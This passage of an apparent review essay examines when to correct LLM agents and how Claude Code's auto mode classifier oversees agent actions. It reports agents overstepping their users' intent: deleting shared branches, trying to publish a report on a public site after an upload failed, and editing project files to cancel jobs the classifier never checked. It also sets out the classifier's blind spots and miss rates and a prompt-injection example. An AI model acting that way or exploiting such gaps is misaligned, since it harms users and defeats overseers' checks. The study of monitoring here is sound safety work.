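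A larger critic was no more accurate. Vasudev and colleagues trained a version with 14 billion parameters, 23 times as many as the smaller critic, in four configurations. AUROC ranged from 0.752 to 0.927. They blame the narrow training data, which came from only two benchmarks. They tested only the larger critic's predictions and never used it to correct an agent.

They also estimated what a perfect predictor could achieve by correcting only the runs that would have failed. This reduces $d$ to zero, so the gain is simply $p\,r$:

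| HotPotQA | Alone | Rollback with the calibrated critic | Rollback with perfect prediction | Better of two complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction would raise success by only 4 to 8 points over the agent alone. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that prediction is not the main bottleneck. But compared with the actual critic, perfect prediction would raise success by 10 points for Qwen and nearly 30 for MiniMax. Better prediction would therefore prevent most of the harm, but a larger gain over the agent alone would also require a correction that makes more failing runs succeed.

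Choosing the better of two complete runs can reach a higher success rate because it never interrupts the agent. But it takes twice the work, and the figures in the table apply only if the better run is always chosen. It also suits questions better than tasks with side effects, since discarding a run doesn't undo actions such as sending emails.

The last column of the table shows that Qwen's second complete run solved about 11 of the 43 tasks per 100 that its first run had failed, a recovery rate of about 26% with no correction. By symmetry, the second run should fail about 11 of the 57 that the first had solved. The estimates of $r$ and $d$ include such chance reversals. These cancel on average in $\Delta$, so a pilot still gives a fair estimate of the net effect, but they don't cancel in the calculated threshold, $d/(r+d)$. If only chance changed the outcomes, $pr$ would equal $(1-p)d$ and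 the threshold would equal the agent's own failure rate. The fall of 28.8 points for the agent that fails 40% of the time is therefore an illustration, and a pilot with that agent might give quite different rates.

The disruption rate clearly varies between agents and between tasks. Qwen's was 56% in the ALFWorld pilot, but 19% in the set of 100 HotPotQA runs, where correction broke 11 runs and rescued 7. MiniMax's fall from 64% to about 38% on HotPotQA requires a disruption rate of at least 40%. (The pooled counts that Vasudev and colleagues give for HotPotQA and GAIA don't fit their success rates. For Qwen they list 66 rescued runs and 31 broken ones, which would be a net gain, although every variant lowered its success on both benchmarks.)

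### Better agents leave less to rescue

The exact threshold may not carry over to another agent, but the weights in the formula do. As an agent improves, $p$ falls, so there are fewer runs to rescue and more to break. Correction breaks even when

$$\frac{d}{r} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When an agent fails on 90% of tasks, the disruption rate can be up to nine times the recovery rate without lowering the agent's success rate. At a failure rate of 50%, the disruption rate can be no higher than the recovery rate, and at 5% it can be at most one nineteenth of the recovery rate. For example, if the agent fails on 5% of tasks and correction rescues 40% of failing runs, correction can break no more than about 2% of successful runs.

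The operator can reach such a low disruption rate with gentler corrections or a more selective trigger. If one in five needless interventions breaks a run, the trigger can fire on at most about one in ten successful runs. This limits how often the system can correct the agent, but it can still measure as often as the operator wants if the agent never sees the measurements.

The pilot's numbers favour correction only when an agent fails more than about 82% of the time, and agents already fail less often than that. Wang, An and colleagues report ALFWorld success rates of 76.4% for GPT-5.1 and 59.3% for Gemini-3-Flash. In their set-up, even Qwen3-8B succeeded 31.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% in Vasudev and colleagues' full test. A 69% failure rate is well below the threshold, so a change of set-up alone could turn the expected gain from correction into a loss.

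Stronger agents' failures also seem harder to predict. In a study of 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so ability may not be the cause. If the pattern holds, triggers will become less selective as agents get stronger, even though stronger agents need more selective triggers.

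### LLM overseers step in too early

Many systems let an LLM decide when to intervene, and LLMs tend to intervene readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, act as a student on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A teacher model read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send one message, which ended its oversight. The teacher had the correct solution throughout but didn't know whether the student would reach it.

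On average, the four teacher models intervened in 90% of runs, after only 18% of the student's reasoning. Their messages corrected a wrong answer in 25.5% of cases and made a right one wrong in 5.4%. The student alone failed 57% of the problems, so these figures correspond to a recovery rate of about 40%, a disruption rate of about 11% and a threshold of about 22%. Frequent intervention helped on average because the student was weak and the teacher had the answer, and neither condition holds when overseeing a capable agent on an unsolved task.

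Teo and colleagues also gave 30 of the brain teasers to human teachers, 25 of whom worked under the same conditions as the models:

| | Humans | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an intervention | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of intervention | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Interventions when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |

The last row covers only six problems, so the human figure is imprecise. When the teachers could read the full reasoning and knew whether the answer was right, the LLMs' figure in that row fell to zero. The humans' figure was 40%, partly because some of them wrote to praise the student or point out a flawed step. The LLMs could hold back when they knew the student had succeeded, but they rarely waited to see whether the student would succeed.

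Instructions made little difference. On debugging problems, GPT-5.2 intervened every time, even when the prompt told it to do so only if truly necessary. It also intervened after the first piece of text whether that piece had 50 characters or 300, which suggests that it hardly responded to the student's reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash was more selective in mathematics, intervening in 37% of all runs and in 13% of the runs the student would have got right. These models acted as tutors and could speak only once, so an LLM overseeing an agent may behave differently. Still, an operator should measure how often a judge interrupts successful runs before letting it control a trigger.

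### More specific corrections and more serious failures

Vasudev and colleagues deliberately used simple corrections. A general warning doesn't tell the agent what is wrong. More specific advice can change both rates, but not always for the better. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% with Qwen but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% with MiniMax.

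Other systems have had more success with specific help. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that diagnoses a failure, such as a loop, and retrieves lessons from earlier recoveries. At 200 points where it had intervened, they continued the run twice from the same state, once with the help and once without. The run with help scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25, and the other 101 pairs tied.

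Choosing when to intervene still mattered. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Sentry raised the agent's average reward from 0.170 to 0.468. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether help was needed, the reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent alone. Liu and colleagues' triggered advice to coding agents also made many more failing runs succeed than successful runs fail. Zhang and colleagues found that states with the same risk of failure can differ in whether intervening helps, so a trigger can also select states directly by whether help would benefit the agent.

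The results also come from one small model and two larger open-weight ones, all much weaker than current frontier models. A stronger agent might ignore mistaken warnings more easily, which would lower $d$. It might also have already considered everything the critic could suggest, which would lower $r$.

The formula counts every failed task equally, whether the agent gave a wrong answer or deleted a database. Suppose an agent loses 29 successful tasks per 100 to correction, as in the 40% example, but one run in 100 would otherwise do serious damage and correction prevents half of these incidents. About 58 successful tasks are then lost for each incident prevented. That would be far too many to avoid misplacing a folder of files, but perhaps acceptable to avoid permanently losing a company's customer records.

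## Triggering on the expected benefit of help instead of the risk of failure

A failure predictor estimates how a run will end if nobody corrects it. The decision to correct also depends on how the run would end with a correction, which may rescue only one of two runs that are equally likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues trained a trigger on outcomes both with and without correction. On 300 simulated household tasks, it called a stronger model less often than a trigger based on failure risk, and more of the tasks succeeded.

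### Two runs with the same risk

Zhang and colleagues use two states, both with a failure score of 0.82, to illustrate the problem. In state A, a stronger model could still finish the task. In state B, the task will fail no matter who takes over, perhaps because the agent has done something irreversible.

Their scoring gives 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for quitting, and deducts 0.05 for a handoff to the stronger model. (It also deducts a little for each step, which this example ignores.) Suppose that the agent would fail 82% of the time from either state. The stronger model would succeed 90% of the time from state A, but only as often as the agent from state B. The expected utilities are then:

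| State | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | Hand off |
| B | −0.64 | −0.69 | 0 | Quit |

The *advantage* of a correction is the expected utility with it minus the expected utility without it:

$$\tau_i(Z_t) = Q_i(Z_t) - Q_{\text{continue}}(Z_t).$$

Here $Z_t$ is the run so far and $Q_i$ is the expected utility of choosing option $i$ at that point. The handoff has an advantage of 1.39 in state A and −0.05 in state B, where it only adds its own cost. (If help is free and every task counts equally, the average advantage is the change in success rate that the recovery and disruption rates determine.)

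A threshold below 0.82 triggers a handoff in both states and one above it triggers a handoff in neither, so every threshold gets at least one state wrong. A more complicated rule that uses only the score has the same problem, because it has to treat the two states alike.

Failure risk alone is enough to decide when to ask for help if the helper is equally reliable everywhere. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) shows that if the helper succeeds with probability $q$, asking carries a penalty $\gamma$ and failure carries a penalty $L$, then at the last step the agent should ask whenever its own chance of success is below $q - \gamma/L$. With a 90% reliable helper and a penalty for asking that is 5% of the penalty for failure, the threshold is 85%. In the example above, however, $q$ is 0.9 in one state and 0.18 in the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains more generally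 that a threshold on risk is optimal only if the advantage of intervening rises or falls steadily with risk.

That condition can also fail when humans are the ones who need help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a study of unemployment insurance in which the predicted length of a person's claim was generally unrelated to how much they gained from extra services.

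### Why recalibrating the score does not help

Calibration means that runs scored 0.8 fail 80% of the time. It is a weak requirement, because a predictor that assigns every run the agent's average failure rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish riskier runs from safer ones.

Common methods of recalibration pass every score through a rising curve $T$. Because the curve always rises,

$$T(s) > T(c) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s > c.$$

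A threshold of $c$ on the old scale therefore selects the same runs as a threshold of $T(c)$ on the new scale. If recalibration turns 0.82 into 0.60, it does so for both state A and state B. The scores become more accurate as probabilities, but the operator can still only choose among the same sets of runs to correct.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on ALFWorld, the household simulation that Vasudev and colleagues also used. Recalibration reduced the average error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the resulting decisions were no better, even after a new search for the best thresholds. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was the best option in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed across the whole range of scores.

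Calibration still matters if an operator fixes the threshold in advance, for example at 0.6, because recalibration then moves runs across it. It also matters for rules that calculate expected costs directly from the probabilities.

### Trying every option from the same point

An ordinary log records what happened after the option the system chose, so it can't show what another option would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes through *prefix branching*:

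1. They record a complete run and choose a point in it.
2. They reset the environment and replay the recorded actions up to that point. If any step differs from the original, they discard the replay.
3. From that point they let the agent continue to the end. They then restore the same point, hand the run to a helper and record that outcome too. Quitting always scores zero.

The agents used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had 20 steps per task. In most experiments, the helper was ALFWorld's built-in expert planner. Each branch ran only once, so luck could affect the result, but repeating the branches five times at 72 points changed the best option at only three.

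A controller then learns from these outcomes. It uses 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence, to choose whether to continue, hand off or quit. Once deployed, it never tries out branches, and each decision takes 1.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so it can assess the agent at every step while rarely correcting it.

Zhang and colleagues judge a controller by its average *regret* over all test points. Regret is the utility of the best option minus the utility of the option the controller chose. In the example above, quitting in state A has a regret of 0.75 and handing off in state B has a regret of 0.69.

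### Changing only what the trigger learns to predict

To isolate the effect of the prediction target, Zhang and colleagues kept the features, the learning method and the search for thresholds the same and changed only the training label. They did this in 26 repetitions of the experiment, then in eight more with decision points spread through each run:

| What the controller learns to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, points throughout the run |
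|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Advantage of a handoff | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Whether a handoff will succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Utility of a handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of a handoff, separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Replacing the failure label with the utility of a handoff reduced regret by about 80%, from 0.513 to 0.094. The last row also needs a different decision rule because it has two predictions to compare. Predicting the utility of continuing made little difference, so the improvement came from information about the helper rather than a finer measure of how badly the agent was doing.

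The advantage itself was not the best label, because the difference between two utilities doesn't show whether either option is worth taking. If continuing is worth −0.9 and a handoff −0.8, the advantage is 0.1 and the right choice is to quit. If they are worth 0.8 and 0.9, the advantage is still 0.1, but the right choice is to hand off. A trigger that can also stop the run therefore needs more information than the expected improvement from a correction.

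At the points spread through each run, the usual failure trigger did slightly worse than always handing off, with a regret of 0.286 against 0.263. The planner was so capable that a handoff was the best option at 78% of these points. An operator with such a good and cheap helper would have little reason to be selective about when to hand off.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simpler system, which classifies single texts as high-stakes or low-stakes. A probe that needs little compute scores every text and can refer it to a larger model. An earlier method refers the texts on which the probe is least certain. Pona and colleagues instead trained a second probe to predict how much closer to the truth the larger model would be than the first probe. With referrals limited to 35% of texts, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate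 than the earlier one. In one case, the first probe was confidently wrong about a conversation on damaging a car's tyres, so the earlier method did not refer it. The second probe predicted a large benefit and sent the text to the larger model, which classified it correctly.

### Fewer handoffs and more successes

In the offline tests, each controller made decisions at fixed points in recorded runs, so its decisions couldn't affect what happened next. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the controllers live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 replacing the planner as the helper. After each step by the small agent, the controller chose whether to let it continue, hand the task to GPT-5.4 or end the run. After a handoff, GPT-5.4 worked alone until the run ended.

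| Policy | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Handed off | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 24% | 76% | 0% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | −0.39 |
| Trigger on failure risk | 37% | 36% | 27% | 48% | −0.15 |
| Trigger on the value of each option | 45% | 27% | 28% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.01 |

The value-based trigger made 39 fewer handoffs than the failure trigger and completed 23 more tasks. It also did better than handing off every task. It made only 105 handoffs, so at least 30 of its 135 successes came without GPT-5.4. This is the clearest case so far of fewer corrections producing better results. The two triggers quit almost equally often, so the improvement must come from which runs each one handed off, continued or ended, and when. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came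 from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to quit.

By the study's own scoring, the best controller was barely better than giving up at once, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for that comparison. The difference is small because a failure loses as much as a success gains, and step penalties took another 0.15 off the average run. If failures carried no penalty beyond those for steps and handoffs, the same results would give the value-based trigger an average utility of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for both the failure trigger and constant handoffs. The value-based trigger therefore beats the other ways of using GPT-5.4 with or without the harsh failure penalty, but whether the agent is worth running at all depends on that penalty.

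When a handoff happens can matter, as well as which run is handed off. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) also studied handoffs on ALFWorld, using 75 tasks that a weaker model failed and a stronger one could solve from the start. The stronger model solved 56 of them when it took over three actions before the recommended point, 52 at that point and 47 three actions later. In a separate check on 50 tasks, small shifts in timing made almost no difference. A later handoff may sometimes work better than an immediate one. Of 65 tasks that both models had failed from the start, the stronger model solved 12 when it took over after 16 actions, although some of these successes may have been lucky second attempts.

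### Weaker helpers and harder predictions

Much of the offline improvement depended on an expert that could rescue most runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested worse experts, in six repetitions each:

| Expert | Regret, failure label | Regret, handoff utility | Regret, both utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its actions random | 0.609 | 0.124 | 0.099 |
| 40% of its actions random | 0.597 | 0.350 | 0.126 |
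| Stops after two steps | 0.232 | 0.316 | 0.106 |
| Stops after three steps | 0.347 | 0.434 | 0.214 |

With an expert that stopped early, predicting only the utility of a handoff worked worse on average than predicting failure. Predicting the utility of letting the agent continue as well still worked better than predicting failure. A capable expert fails mainly when the task can no longer be completed, so a low handoff utility also indicates that the agent should quit. An expert that stops after two steps can fail on a task the agent would have finished, so the controller must also predict how well the agent would do without a handoff.

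The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the correction was to have the same model check its own answer. The value-based controller reduced regret only from 0.423 to 0.394 on the mathematics set GSM8K and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, and the second difference could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the self-check with the correct answer, the improvement rose to 0.127 on GSM8K but hardly changed on HotpotQA, which suggests that the weak self-check was the main limit on GSM8K. In small ALFWorld trials, asking the agent's own model to reflect or replan did better than continuing at no more than one of eight points, and every controller learned to quit instead.

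Results on newer models give another reason for caution. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, compared several kinds of help on nine benchmarks, using an agent that ran on Qwen3.5-9B. They called a stronger model only if the agent's run ended in a visible error, a refusal or an overlong answer. This raised the score by about one point, because 89% of the agent's failures showed none of these signs. A router that chose the type of help for each task scored about 40%, compared with 45% for one fixed configuration.

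Making the choice once per benchmark worked much better. Jin and colleagues ran both models on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark and switched to the stronger model only on benchmarks where it scored higher. This scored 57.4 on average and cost 36% less than using GPT-5.6 Sol for everything, which scored 53.5. The pilot also selects by expected benefit, but it decides once for a whole type of task, so it needs neither a monitor nor branching. Zhang and colleagues' controller tries to distinguish recoverable runs from lost ones within the same benchmark, which the pilot can't do.

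### Learning the benefit without replaying runs

Recording both outcomes takes about twice as long as letting the agent continue alone, and replaying to points late in a run is slow. In the experiment with points throughout the run, each repetition took 4 to 17 hours. But the controller doesn't need every branch. In a version with four options, trying only the alternatives with the least certain predictions retained 92% of the improvement with a quarter of the extra branches, compared with 79% for a random quarter.

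Replay also requires an environment that behaves the same way each time, which is often feasible for software tasks. *AgentBaton* (2026) restores an agent's workspace by replaying its actions in a container (an isolated computing environment), then lets another model take over. For robots, *RESCUE* (2026) restores a saved state and continues from it between 4 and 16 times, because one or two successes could be luck. But nobody can replay a conversation with a real customer or take back a payment to see what would have happened otherwise.

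*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can keep missed opportunities for help below a chosen limit with the fewest requests by asking whenever the probability that help would improve its output is above a threshold. The system learns this threshold during use. It always asks when the probability is above the current threshold, and asks at random, with a small chance, when it is below. If that chance is 10%, each useful request below the threshold counts ten times, to represent the similar cases in which the system did not ask. In tests on four kinds of task with three models each, one version of the system asked for help less often than the models did when deciding for themselves, and missed about as many opportunities.

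Kiyani and colleagues can tell whether help was useful because the agent answers on its own before asking. When an agent hands over a half-finished run, there is no such answer to compare. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) instead randomizes interventions during runs and compares average outcomes over groups of similar decisions, such as whether to review a proposed order cancellation. This doesn't require replaying runs, but it estimates the benefit for a group, not for a particular run. It also randomly leaves some actions uncorrected, which is reasonable only when mistakes are easy to reverse.

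## Replacing approval of every action with an automatic check in Claude Code

Most of the evidence on when to correct an LLM agent comes from benchmark tasks, where a mistake harms nobody. But Claude Code works on people's files and servers, and Anthropic changed the agent's default oversight in 2026. In *manual mode*, a person has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests in advance. In *auto mode*, a separate language model called the classifier checks consequential actions, and the agent continues working unless the classifier blocks one.

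Manual mode was the original default. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that manual mode's prompts made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Auto mode monitors the agent almost continuously but rarely interrupts it. It automatically checks most actions that could do harm, so the person can review actions less often than when approving every one.

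Manual mode was also less thorough in practice than it sounds, so for many users auto mode replaced very little review. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

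### Three tiers and two stages

Claude Code sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

- **Allow-list.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any program, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the check.
- **Edits inside the project.** These also run at once, on the reasoning that version control lets the user review them later.
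- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project go to the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second is slower and reasons in writing about whatever the first flags. Their inputs differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all the computation the first used to read the material.

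More than twenty rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and sending data to outsiders. The classifier also considers what the user authorized, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a project), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. Auto mode is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

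The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the results that its tools return. If the classifier read the reasoning, an agent that had wrongly concluded that a file was its own to delete might persuade the classifier too. Tool results can carry instructions from an attacker, so a separate probe scans them and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

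Anthropic also tried showing the classifier other combinations of information. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest of these but blocked things the user had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen combination is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

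When the classifier blocks an action, the run continues. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around it. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

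After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead. It also blocks an action if the check returns no verdict. Auto GCAS does nothing when a sensor fails, but Claude Code can block by default because a needless block is far less dangerous than a needless recovery and usually requires only one retry.

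### From 850 false alarms to 40

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user would have approved.

| | Harmless actions blocked | False alarms per 10,000 harmless actions | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 850 | 6.6% |
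| Both stages | 0.4% | 40 | 17% |

The second stage can clear an action that the first has flagged, but never sees the actions that the first has passed. Adding it can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. The share of harmless actions blocked and the share of overeager actions caught are each the product of the two stages' rates:

$$0.085 \times 0.047 \approx 0.004, \qquad 0.934 \times 0.889 \approx 0.83.$$

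The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that reach it, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones.

Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. The first stage alone would raise 850 false alarms and catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous actions, so roughly one alarm in 92 would be real. Both stages together would raise 40 false alarms and catch about 8, so about one alarm in six would be real. The second stage would therefore prevent 810 false alarms but let through about one more dangerous action.

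False alarms cause needless retries, and they also count towards the limit of twenty blocks. With the first stage alone, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 235 checked actions on average, and the user would have to go back to approving prompts. With both stages, it would reach the limit after about 5,000. If the second stage only reduced retries, it would look like a poor trade, because losing a production database could easily do more harm than 810 needless retries.

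The 17% miss rate is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 52 actions, 9 of which were missed. It is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier may take this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall. A user who was paying attention could immediately say whether they had meant to allow the action.

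### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's August 2026 study tested how attentive people are to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

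| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Even if the testers could have stopped commands that the classifier missed, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

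Testers also became less careful as a session went on, a pattern known as *approval fatigue*. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start, which could explain some of the decline.

These rates change the result of the invented 100-step run used earlier to compare the costs of oversight. At 20 units of harm per step off course, approving every action had the lowest total (105 units, against 168 for a rule check), but only because the reviewer noticed the first bad step. If the reviewer notices each bad step with a probability of 17%, about five get through first and the total rises to 203. At 5%, about 18 get through and the total is 467. To match the rule check, the reviewer would have to notice about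 one bad step in four. (The calculation gives the reviewer a fresh chance at every step, which is generous to someone who has stopped reading.)

The gap between 13.6% and 89% may not be the difference auto mode makes in practice. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, so a bad approval put nothing of theirs at risk, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own work. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is deciding whether a user has agreed to something. A classifier that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command, so it matters how often auto mode blocks harmless actions. The evidence that it rarely does comes from Anthropic's employees, not from these sessions.

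Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of the proposed actions if that many were fine. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval before starting work. They may disagree more often with plans than with single commands, but the figure shows that they don't approve everything.

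Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although human reviewers in a study caught at most 17% of dangerous commands. The advice could still be right, because someone checking three important commands on a system they know may do better than a paid tester on the fiftieth prompt. The study did not measure how well users in that situation do.

### Harm in real sessions

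Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

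This evidence covers real projects, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, it would flag 63 sessions with serious harm per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. The comparison reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

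Users also chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may keep manual approval because their mistakes can do serious harm, which would make manual mode look worse. But auto mode sessions may run longer and so contain more chances for harm. A trial that randomly assigned the mode would settle both questions.

### Edits and scripts that the classifier does not inspect

The day after Anthropic published these results, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He was most concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a software package might include instructions to download files with a particular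 tool before running the tests, and that tool might steal data. Willison would rather limit which data and tools an agent can reach.

Anthropic's documentation treats auto mode and sandboxes (isolated environments) as compatible. Auto mode decides whether an action runs, and a sandbox limits what the action can reach. On prompt injection, Anthropic cites a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried each of 72 attacks ten times. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

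Anthropic and the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier in a two-week exercise. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

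Two groups of outside researchers found higher miss rates on tasks designed to be difficult. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the scale of the action often weren't. They then checked every action that changed something against a list of permitted targets:

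| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it never checks | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits exposed a gap in the tiers. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored data in files inside the project folder. The classifier could block a shell command that tried to cancel someone else's job, but nothing checked an edit that deleted the same job from the file. The agent often edited the file because the usual command was missing, and it wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

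Ji and colleagues say their 81.0% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The gap matters most where a project folder holds live operational data, since version control can restore an ordinary source file. Their test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and predates the changes Anthropic announced in August. Still, it shows that nearly continuous measurement can leave out an entire type of action, which here made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something.

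*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and builds the program again. But what it deletes depends on a file called the Makefile, and in one of the paper's examples it deletes the source code and the project's history. Auto mode's rules tell the classifier to judge an action by its real effects, including those of any script the agent has written. But the classifier can't judge a script that was already in the project, because it doesn't see the contents of files the agent reads.

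Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records what changes. An LLM approver reads a short report of the changes, and Caper restores the earlier state if the approver objects. Like the run-time assurance monitors for aircraft and cars, Caper checks the result of an action before committing to it, but it gets that result by running the command instead of simulating it.

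Wu and colleagues tested both approaches on SABER, a set of 682 risky development tasks, and on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each of these 102 tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approver | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-tool tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
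| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in a separate test system | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the report of effects | – | 17.6% | 61.8% |

The last row shows why a stricter classifier wouldn't be enough. Without the report, the approver prevented much of the harm only by blocking most of the safe twins too. The report let it tell harmful cases from their safe twins. As with the trigger for biased reasoning, the quality of the measurement limited how well any threshold could work.

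Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so these figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic runs it. Caper is also their own system, and it can't undo anything that has already left the sandbox, such as a message to a remote service. Anthropic has begun to give the classifier more evidence about a command's effects, including the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work and, before an upload, whether the destination is public.

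### How experienced users supervise

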